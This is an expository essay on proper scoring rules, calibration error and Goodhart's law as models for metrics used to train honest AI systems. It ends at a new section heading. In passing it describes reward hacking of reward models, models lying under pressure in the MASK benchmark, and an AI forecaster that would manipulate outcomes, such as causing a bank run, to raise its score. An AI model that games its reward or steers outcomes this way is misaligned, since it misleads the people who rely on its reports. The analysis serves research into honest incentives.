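# Proper scoring rules and truthful elicitation as models for metrics that can be optimized

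## What it means for a metric to reward the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance, the rule computes a score from that forecast and whether it rains. The rule is proper if, given what she believes, she can expect no better score than the one she gets by reporting that belief. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known proper rule in 1950, for checking weather forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and the name, apparently, to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed these rules during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Economists and computer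 scientists later looked for ways to elicit honest reports on questions whose answers are never learned, and developers of language models now use proper scores as training signals.

Suppose a measure tracks honesty well among today's models, so that models with higher values mislead people less. If a developer then trains the next model to raise that value, the link may not hold. Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general version of it, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

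Language models are a well-studied case. People cannot grade every output, so developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people would prefer, then train the language model to score higher on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers performance as measured by a better one. The same thing happened when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score.

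*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains this statistically by treating the measure as the true goal plus an error. Selecting for high values picks out cases where the goal is high and cases where the error is high, and the mix depends on which of the two produces extreme values more often. If extreme errors are common enough, strong selection mostly finds cases with large errors. The correlation between measure and goal then falls toward zero, and in the worst case it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. A developer can watch for this drift, as *Better Call Reward* (2026) does for legal reasoning models by tracking the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window of training. But computing this correlation requires the true reward, and a developer who had plenty of true-reward data would presumably train on that instead.

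Goodhart's law concerns a correlation that held among the reports people or models made before anyone optimized the measure, whereas properness concerns which report scores highest. If the honest report scores highest, then optimizing the score harder leads toward honesty. So for any measure, we need to find out which report maximizes it.

### Terms

A report is whatever the scored party states, such as a probability, an answer or a text. The outcome is the true answer, and resolution is the later observation of the outcome, which allows the report to be checked. A score is a number that depends on the report and the outcome. It can be a reward or a loss, and changing its sign turns one into the other.

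Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, x) for the reward to a forecaster who reports the distribution P when x happens, and S(P, Q) for the reward she expects on average if her belief is Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. As Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a rule that always gives a reward of zero is proper but not strictly proper, because the forecaster gets the same reward whether she lies or tells the truth. There are many strictly proper scores, one for each strictly convex function (a curve that bends upward everywhere).

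Calibration belongs to a body of reports taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite sample allows an exact measurement, as *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues and made their main metric. It sorts N predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

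ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that were right, and conf(m) is their mean stated confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right, and it gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and a weight of 0.6, the second has no gap, and the ECE is 0.06. A forecaster who always predicts the long-run average gets an ECE near zero, which suggests that ECE is a risky target to optimize.

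When several people report, a mechanism is the set of rules that uses their reports to set their payments. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best strategy for each person, either whatever the others do or, in a weaker version, as long as the others are honest too. The weaker version makes honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own report while the others keep theirs. A strictly proper score on a question that resolves meets the stronger standard, because each person's score doesn't depend on anyone else's report.

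### A forecaster who believes 0.7

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and she reports a probability x. One natural-looking score is 1 minus the absolute error, which is x if the event happens and 1 − x if it doesn't. Her expected score is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which increases with x, so her best report is 1. She expects 0.58 if she reports her true belief and 0.70 if she reports 1. Her best report is also 1 for any other belief above one half, and it is 0 for any belief below one half. Neyman gets the same result with three kinds of weather. A forecaster who believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects 0.54 from reporting those beliefs and 0.70 from reporting a 100% chance of sun.

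The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, and lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports x, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)². She can't avoid the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is the added loss from misreporting, and it is zero only at x = 0.7. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and its expected value is also highest at x = 0.7.

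| Report | 1 − absolute error (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mostly at extreme probabilities, where the logarithmic penalty for being wrong grows without limit. Near the forecaster's true belief, both expected scores change little. A forecaster who reports 0.75 when she believes 0.7 loses 0.0025 in expected Brier score, so even a slight outside incentive to misreport can outweigh that loss.

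Forecasters often have outside reasons to misreport, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze an agent whose report earns a proper score and also triggers an approval decision. If approval requires a report of 0.8, our forecaster loses only 0.01 in expected Brier score by saying 0.8, and she will say it if approval is worth more to her than that. Earlier work had shown that any approval rule other than a straight-line function of the report gives agents a reason to misreport. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, wherever perfect screening is possible, the approval rule that is best for welfare is never a straight line. They also show that the distortion is predictable, so a designer who knows what approval is worth to agents can set the cutoff high enough that only those whose beliefs merit approval gain by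 exaggerating to reach it. The decisions are then correct, though the reports are still inflated.

The guarantee also requires that the forecaster has no control over the outcome and wants to maximize her expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes the second assumption explicit. A forecaster who dislikes risk may not meet it, and may prefer a safer report to the honest one.

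### From incentive to training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs for a prompt, a reward function gives each output a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward outputs more likely. This raises the average reward over many prompts, which is the whole objective as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) sets it out. The model doesn't weigh up payments during training, so its "incentive to be honest" is shorthand. It means that average reward is highest when the model reports honestly, and that training will tend to move the model toward honest reports if the procedure works well.

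The most common reward for questions with checkable answers is correctness-only, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", so training favors guessing. This reward also distorts the model's probabilities. If "yes" is right 70% of the time and a model picks it with probability x, the model earns 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) on average. This is the straight line from the worked example, and it is highest at x = 1, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a model trained this way to be overconfident.

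Putting a proper score into the reward makes truthful reporting the optimum, but training may not reach it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists factors that can harm calibration, such as finite data, imperfect optimization, limited model capacity and shifts in the kind of question, and recommends checking calibration separately on held-out data.

The training algorithm can also shift the optimum without anyone intending it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast events with GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. That spread depends on which outcome occurred, so the division weights the outcomes unequally. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, training pushes reports toward a distribution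 proportional to q(k)/σ(k), where q(k) is the probability of outcome k given the evidence and σ(k) is the spread of scores when k occurs (leaving out a small constant). For example, if an event has probability 0.7 and reports scatter narrowly around 0.7, the spreads of the Brier score when the event occurs and when it doesn't are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, which moves the target from 0.7 to about 0.84. In their experiments, the division worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top answer largely unchanged, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

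### Honest, accurate and useful reports

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three ways in which a weather forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own judgment (consistency), match the weather (quality), and benefit the people who make decisions with it (value). The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives examples in which quality and value differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, but may still be very valuable to the person writing the public forecast.

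A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, whether or not they are well informed. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7 about events that happen 20% of the time. She still expects her best score to come from reporting 0.7. Her average Brier score will be 0.41, against 0.16 for someone who knows the true frequency (lower is better). Over enough resolved questions, the score will reveal her error and can reward her for learning more, but it can't supply the knowledge she lacks. Ye and colleagues prove a version of this split for forecasting agents. The expected shortfall from an ideal forecast is the sum of an information gap (the agent did not find the evidence) and a reporting gap (its probability did not fit the evidence it found). Training on the total may shrink either one. In their runs, swapping the evidence and the readers between trained and untrained models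 indicated that both had improved.

For language models, it is less clear what belief a report should match. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it by behavior. They first give a model a prompt that pressures it to say something false about a fact. They then ask it neutral questions about the same fact several times, take a consistent answer as its belief, and count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current systems from their scores, but the result is good evidence that a test of knowledge can't replace a test of honesty. One weakness of this definition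 is that the belief is itself a report, so a model that gave the same falsehood with and without pressure would count as mistaken rather than lying.

### Kinds of evidence, and the missing answer

Proofs, experiments with people, records of scoring in use and experiments with models all bear on whether a metric can keep reports truthful. Given its assumptions, a proof establishes the optimal report for each possible belief, but not whether actual reporters will give it. Experiments with people test whether reporters respond to a rule as the theory predicts, though usually for small payments and on simple questions. Benchmarks and forecasting platforms show what competitors do when reputation or money depends on the score, but seldom what they would have done under another rule. With models, a researcher can make that comparison directly by training the same model twice and changing only the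 reward. The finding holds for that model and that kind of question, but larger models under longer training may behave differently.

The classical guarantee applies only to questions whose answers become known. Ye and colleagues could train on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket because all of them had ended with recorded outcomes. Ren and colleagues used only verifiable facts and left out anything subjective or widely disputed. Many questions about AI safety have no recorded answer, such as whether a long technical argument contains a flaw that no available reader can find, whether a model would act differently if nothing it did could be discovered, or whether a policy that looks sound today will do damage in twenty years. The last of these will be answered, but far too late to train on, and the others may never be.

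Developers can replace the outcome with a substitute, such as the verdict of a human reviewer or of a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Meteorologists do this in a mild form. Their rain gauges have errors, which the verification group notes they can ignore as long as they are much smaller than the errors of the forecast. A reviewer who understands less than the system under review breaks that condition. The score is then still strictly proper, but for the reviewer's verdict instead of the outcome, so the best report is the probability that the reviewer will say yes. Peer prediction replaces the outcome with another participant's report. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) builds this approach on proper scores. Whether honesty is still the best policy in peer prediction depends on how the participants' information is related.

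## Proofs for questions whose answers become known

Brier proposed his score in 1950 as one that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and I. J. Good suggested the logarithmic score two years later. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. McCarthy also found the general form of every proper score for questions with a finite list of possible answers. Leonard Savage took up the same result in 1971 in his work on subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later proved it for outcomes of any kind, with a simpler argument, in a report that became a journal article in 2007. With this result, a designer can check whether a proposed metric is proper and work out how much each possible lie would worsen a forecaster's expected score.

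### The convex function behind every proper score

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. A score then consists of two rewards for each possible report x: S(x, 1) if the answer is yes and S(x, 0) if it is no. A forecaster who believes that yes has probability q, and who reports x, expects

q · S(x, 1) + (1 − q) · S(x, 0)

For each report x, the expected score as a function of q is a straight line from S(x, 0) at q = 0 to S(x, 1) at q = 1.

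A forecaster with belief q does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at q. Let G(q) be the height of that line at q. G is the maximum of a collection of straight lines, so its slope never decreases and G is convex. If the score is proper, the line for report x is the highest line at q = x, so it touches G there and lies on or below G everywhere else. The line is therefore tangent to G at x.

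The argument also works in reverse. Start with any convex function G, draw the tangent at each x, and read off its height at the two ends, where G′(x) is the slope:

S(x, 1) = G(x) + (1 − x) · G′(x)

S(x, 0) = G(x) − x · G′(x)

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, and the tangent at q touches it at q. So a forecaster with belief q can't do better than report q. If G is strictly convex, all the other tangents pass below the curve at q, and the honest report is the only best one. Apart from some conditions on infinite rewards, the proper scores are therefore exactly the tangents of convex functions, and the strictly proper ones are the tangents of strictly convex functions. For questions with more than two answers, G is a function of the whole list of probabilities, and the reasoning is the same.

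Putting a minus sign in front of the Brier score turns it into a reward. An honest forecaster then expects −q(1 − q), so G(x) = x² − x and its slope is 2x − 1. The two formulas give −(1 − x)² for yes and −x² for no, which is the Brier score with its minus sign. For the logarithmic score, G(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of G is ln x − ln(1 − x), so the formulas give ln x for yes and ln(1 − x) for no.

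Ordinary accuracy, which gives 1 if the answer that the forecaster considers more likely turns out right and 0 otherwise, also fits the pattern. Here G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, whose graph is a V. All reports above one half share the same tangent, the right arm of the V, so 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same reward. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It gives a forecaster reason to say which answer is more likely, but not how much more likely.

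When a question has three or more possible answers, the Brier score depends on how the forecaster spread her probability among the wrong answers, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to the right one. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, under mild conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper score with this property, up to rescaling. Developers use the logarithmic score, with the sign changed, as the loss when they train language models to predict text.

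The same theory covers training on data. Waghmare and Ziegel show that when a model sees some information before it reports, a loss is proper exactly when its expected value is lowest for the true probability given that information. This result concerns the average over unlimited data. On a finite sample, different proper losses lead to different fitted models, even though the losses share the same ideal answer.

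### What a lie costs

A forecaster who believes q and reports x is on the wrong tangent. Her expected loss from the lie is the gap at q between the curve and the tangent drawn at x:

G(q) − G(x) − (q − x) · G′(x)

For the Brier score, the gap is (x − q)². For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/x) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − x)). For a small distortion d, the gap under any smooth score is about half the curvature of G times d². The Brier score has the same curvature everywhere, so a lie of a given size produces the same gap whatever the belief. The curvature of the logarithmic score is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1.

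| Belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0207 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | unlimited |

Under the Brier score, an outside gain of v therefore offsets the expected loss from misreporting a probability by √v. A gain of 0.04, for example, offsets the loss from misreporting by 20 percentage points. If a developer adds a reward for pleasing users to a Brier reward, and users like confident answers, the combined reward is no longer proper, even if both rewards work as intended.

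A designer can strengthen the incentive by multiplying the score by a constant, which keeps it proper but gets expensive. If she pays $100 per unit of Brier score, a 5-point lie costs the forecaster 25 cents. Raising that to a dollar takes $400 per unit, and making a 1-point lie cost a dollar takes $10,000. Other kinds of rescaling can make a proper score improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. The divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this impropriety shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

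A designer can concentrate the incentive on some probabilities instead of strengthening it everywhere. Suppose people use a forecast to decide whether to act, and each acts if the probability is above some threshold. An engineer might evacuate a valley if the chance of a dam failure is above 1%, while someone else might carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 50%. Schervish proved in 1989 that a proper score for yes-or-no questions amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score gives the threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so the 1% threshold gets about 25 times as much weight as the 50% threshold.

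The choice of proper score can change which forecaster wins. Suppose that half the events in a contest have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half have a true probability of 0.01. Ann reports 0.5 for the first half but only 0.0001 for the rare events. Ben reports 0.6 for the first half and gets the rare events exactly right. Ann does far better under the Brier score, with an average shortfall of 0.00005 to Ben's 0.005. Ben wins under the logarithmic score, with a shortfall of 0.010 to Ann's 0.018. More questions wouldn't settle the matter, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. If the rare events are catastrophes, a developer who relies on the Brier score will hardly see the difference between a forecast of one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

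### Quantities that one score can elicit

A designer often wants one number about an uncertain quantity rather than a whole distribution. Squared error elicits the mean. If Y has mean μ, a report r has expected squared error Var(Y) + (r − μ)², which is lowest at r = μ. Absolute error elicits the median. If the forecaster raises her report slightly, her error grows when the outcome lies below the report and shrinks when it lies above, so she should stop where the two are equally likely. This is why a forecaster who believed 0.7 did best under absolute error to report 1, the median of an outcome that was either 0 or 1. Penalizing overestimates and underestimates unequally elicits other percentiles. If underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as overestimates, her best report is the 90th percentile, the level that the outcome exceeds only 10% of the time.

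No score can elicit the variance by itself. Suppose a score elicits some property, and two beliefs P and Q give that property the same value r. Then r is the best report under both P and Q. For a forecaster who thinks P and Q are equally likely to be right, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under P and Q, so r is still her best report. The property must therefore also have the value r for the mixture. The variance fails this test. It is 0 for a forecaster who is sure that the outcome will be 0 and for one who is sure that it will be 10, but it is 25 for a forecaster who gives each of these outcomes a 50% chance.

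Statisticians have made this mistake. Gneiting and Raftery describe a criterion for choosing among statistical models that adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance, where lower is better. A forecaster can lower the total by reporting her mean and claiming that she has no uncertainty, even though the criterion seems to reward predictions that are both close and precise.

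Some natural safety metrics fail the same test. A safety team might want to know the average damage in the worst cases, say the worst half, since the overall average can hide rare disasters. If a forecaster is sure that the damage will be 4, the worst-half average is 4. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of damage 8 and otherwise none, the worst half is equal parts 8 and 0, so its average is again 4. But if she gives each of these views a 50% chance, the worst half is one part 8 to three parts 4, and its average is 5. So no score on a single reported number can make honest reporting the best strategy for this quantity. A percentile of the damage passes the test, which may be a reason to prefer it.

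A designer who wants the variance can ask for both the mean and the mean of the square, which are elicitable and together determine it. A designer can also ask for the whole distribution. For a numerical quantity, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at most y" over every value of y. It equals the absolute error if the forecaster names a single value. The logarithmic score can also be used for distributions over numbers, but its guarantee of truthfulness holds only if the set of permitted reports matches the set of possible outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery recall a 2005 forecasting challenge in which contestants submitted smooth probability densities for quantities that could take only certain values. Contestants could gain by putting artificially tall spikes of density on exactly those values.

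### Forecasts that change their outcome

McCarthy (1956) assumed, among other things, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and notes that most work on scoring rules relies on it. But a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast may change what investors do. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

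Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 if the forecaster reports 0.5, which gives her an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If she reports 0.9 instead, the event becomes 95% likely, perhaps because people act on her report. Her expected loss is then 0.95 · 0.1² + 0.05 · 0.9² = 0.05. Reporting 0.9, which was false before she reported it, greatly reduces her expected loss and nearly doubles the probability of the event.

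*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a report x as honest if f(x) = x, where f(x) is the probability of the event after the forecaster reports x. Such a report is a fixed point of f. There may be several fixed points, or none if f jumps. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example with no fixed point. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing prevents the cases. Any forecast above one half then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

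Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the case of several fixed points with a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming, and f has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one that makes a run less likely. We calculate from their formula that the lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946. An AI that maximized this score would therefore probably cause a run.

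The convex function G shows why honest reports usually don't get the highest expected score. Near an honest report, a lie of size d lowers the expected score by an amount proportional to d², as before. But the lie also moves the probability of the event by f′(x) · d, which changes the expected score by G′(x) · f′(x) · d. For a small enough d, the second effect is larger unless G′(x) or f′(x) is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. They also prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases in which the only fixed point has a lower expected score than a dishonest report, even when the world dampens the forecaster's influence.

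The same calculation gives the size of the error. Where the optimal report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

x − f(x) = f′(x) · G′(x) / G″(x)

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(x) · (x − 0.5). If each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the event's probability by 0.2 points, an optimal report of 0.9 overstates that probability by 8 points. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for any number of outcomes. Their simulations of a simple setting with the Brier score often produced errors larger than 5 to 10 points.

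The formula also suggests choosing a G whose slope is small compared with its curvature. The function G(x) = e^(kx) has a slope-to-curvature ratio of 1/k, so a large k forces the optimal report close to the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that scores can make the best report arbitrarily close to honest on yes-or-no questions if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, and that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even on yes-or-no questions, a large k makes the penalties for lying very uneven. With k = 10, the curvature at 0.9 is about 3,000 times the curvature at 0.1, so the score penalizes lies about unlikely events far less than lies about likely ones. The forecaster can also still do harm. With a large k, her best report in the bank example is near 0.9, because that fixed point has the highest reward. Using e^(−kx) instead would steer her toward 0.1, but the designer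 has to know in advance which outcome is good.

A developer can avoid the incentive to influence outcomes by training differently. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to fixed points or close to them, including repeated retraining in which each new model fits the outcomes that followed the previous model's forecasts. This retraining treats those outcomes as given, so it never rewards a model for causing them. Ye and colleagues trained a model on finished Polymarket events, whose outcomes it couldn't influence. Rewarding a deployed model for the scores of its live forecasts would reward influence as well as accuracy. Even without that reward, retraining may settle at the fixed point where the bank fails.

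Forecasters can also change the question. During the pandemic, some kept to horizons so short that policy had no time to respond. Boeken and colleagues study conditional forecasts, such as the number of cases with distancing and the number without it. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under several emission scenarios. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, the right answer no longer depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is sure to exist only in this situation.

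A correct answer exists, but ordinary proper scores may not elicit it, since the forecast can affect which condition comes about. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probability. This removes the part of the Brier loss that comes from the event's uncertainty, so forecasters no longer gain by making the event predictable. For a yes-or-no event, the product (x − y₁)(x − y₂) is such an estimate if y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes that followed the same forecast x, because its expected value is (x − f(x))². In the earlier example, the honest 0.5 would get an expected loss of 0 and the manipulative 0.9 a loss of 0.0025. But the estimate requires two outcomes under the same forecast, which a one-time event such as a particular bank's failure doesn't provide. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*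 (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model, which allow a simple class of scores to remove the incentive to manipulate.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

People usually make conditional forecasts to inform a decision. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies a principal, such as a firm, who asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if she takes it. She follows the recommendation, sees the outcome and pays the expert, but she never learns what the other actions would have led to.

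Suppose she pays the expert a Brier score for his prediction. The best action on average leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. Another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. In the version of the score Oesterheld and Conitzer use, where higher is better, an honest prediction earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. So the expert recommends the bad action and predicts its result perfectly, and checking his forecasts against outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

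Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments that never give an expert a reason to recommend a worse action. They prove that the only fact about the recommended action's outcome that such a payment can strictly reward the expert for reporting honestly is the expected utility. It can't strictly reward an honest report of the variance or of the probability of a particular outcome. For example, a company might ask an adviser whether to release a product and how likely the release is to cause a serious accident. The company can reward good advice and an honest estimate of the expected utility, but any payment that also strictly rewards an honest estimate of the accident's probability will sometimes give the adviser a reason to recommend the worse choice.

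The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, if the expert reports an expected utility of m, the principal can give him m shares, each paying the utility y that the project achieves, and charge him m²/2. If he thinks the project is worth μ, he expects to earn m · μ − m²/2, which is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. An action worth 3 would earn him 4.5 and an action worth 5 would earn him 12.5, so for positive values he recommends the better action and reports its value truthfully. The function μ²/2 is convex, as before, and also increases with the project's value.

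Shares have drawbacks. With several experts, the principal can't let anyone profit from the project's failure, so she can't allow short-selling. She also can't pay experts according to how much they changed her mind, and an expert whose information turned out to be worthless may earn as much as one whose information changed the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or her ability to report honestly. For example, an expert with shares in her reported satisfaction would gain by making her easier to satisfy.

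Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a payment tied to utility makes the payment strictly proper for the forecast as well. The added score still favors predictable actions, so it has to be small compared with the differences in value between actions, which the principal may not know.

Chen, Kash and coauthors (2014) solved the problem in a different way. Their principal chooses at random, giving every action at least a small probability. She scores the forecast for the action she takes and divides the score by the probability of taking that action. If she takes an action once in a hundred times, she multiplies its score by 100, so on average each forecast counts as though she had tested it every time. The expert then has a strict incentive to be honest about every action and about the full range of outcomes. But the principal must sometimes take an action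 she believes is wrong, and the payments vary greatly. This may be fine for choosing between two advertisements, but it's hard to imagine anyone accepting it for a decision that could end in disaster.

*Joint Scoring Rules* instead puts several forecasters in zero-sum competition. If each receives her own score minus her rival's, steering the principal toward a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. This depends on the forecasters knowing about the same things. Under a plain difference of scores, a forecaster who knows much more than her rival about one action gains most when the principal chooses that action.

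A milder version of the problem arises when someone has to report on their own choice. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, consider experiments in which subjects answer a question and then state how likely their answer is to be right. Suppose a subject gives her best answer a 40% chance and knows that another answer is wrong. If the reward for her stated confidence is 1 minus the Brier loss, she expects 0.76 after giving her best answer, but she can get 1 by choosing the answer she knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If this reward is large enough compared with the payment for a right answer, she will answer wrongly on purpose. A language model would have the same incentive under a reward that scores its confidence in an answer it chose itself.

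The Brier score causes this because its convex function is as high at 0 as at 1. Pęski and Stewart instead use a lottery that economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the subject's stated confidence, she wins a prize if her answer is right. Otherwise she wins the prize with a probability equal to the number drawn. Reporting her true confidence p gives her a (1 + p²)/2 chance of the prize, which is 0.58 for an answer she thinks is 40% likely to be right and 0.5 for one she knows is wrong. This chance increases with p over the whole range, so she has no reason to sabotage her answer.

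The method works for multiple-choice questions because the chance of being right is proportional to the expected payment. Pęski and Stewart prove that a researcher can always ask how much a subject expects to earn, or how much she expects to lose compared with the best choice, without distorting the choice. When some mistakes reduce the payment more than others, the chance that her choice is the best one is no longer proportional to the expected payment, and in many such problems no payment can elicit that chance honestly without distorting the choice. On a test with several questions, a researcher can ask how much a subject expects her score to improve from one half to the other, but not how likely her total is to exceed a cutoff. A researcher can avoid these limits by asking how likely the subject thinks each possible state is and then paying at random for either the choice or the stated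 belief, but this quickly becomes tedious with more than a few states.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

A risk-averse forecaster would accept a lower expected payment to reduce the difference between what she is paid for yes and for no. Under the Brier score, she can do this by reporting a probability closer to one half than the one she believes.

Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, work out the optimal report for a very general class of preferences. For a standard type of risk aversion (constant absolute risk aversion) and the Brier score, their result reduces to an equation for the report x of someone who believes q:

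ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) − c · (2x − 1)

Here c is the size of the payments multiplied by the strength of the risk aversion. With c = 0, the report equals the belief. With c = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports about 0.64. This is fairly strong risk aversion, since she would value a coin flip between the lowest and highest payments the same as a sure payment 38% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Cutting the payments to a tenth lowers c to 0.1 and raises her report to 0.69.

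Chambers and colleagues prove that this works in general. If a designer knows an upper limit on this kind of risk aversion, she can scale down any proper score until every report lies within a chosen distance of the belief. But smaller payments also make lying cheaper, so outside motives can more easily outweigh the loss. With a tenth of the payments, a 5-point lie that cost 25 cents costs 2.5 cents. A designer who worries about both problems therefore faces a conflict, because she needs large payments to outweigh outside motives and small ones to limit the effect of risk aversion.

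Economists often avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. The score then sets the probability of winning, and a subject who maximizes expected utility wants that probability to be as high as possible, whatever her attitude to risk. The idea goes back to experiments by Roth and Malouf in 1979, and a version by Hossain and Okui from 2013 has become popular. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the score must be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic score over its full range. Subjects also need to understand the method, and experiments have to test whether they do.

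Risk neutrality is a better assumption for language models than for people, because training that maximizes a model's average reward is risk-neutral by construction. The assumption fails for both if only the top scorer wins a prize, since a contestant who is behind then gains from taking risks.

Some people may not have a single probability in mind. Chambers and colleagues discuss a forecaster who considers a range of probabilities possible and judges each option by its worst case over that range. She will report the probability in that range where G is lowest, which under the Brier score is the one closest to one half. If she thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, she reports 0.6, and if her range includes one half, she reports 0.5. A reader can't tell from a report of 0.5 whether she is confident that the chances are even or has almost no idea. Paying her in chances of a prize deals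 with her attitude to the prize but doesn't remove her doubt about the probability.

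## Proofs about calibration error as a target

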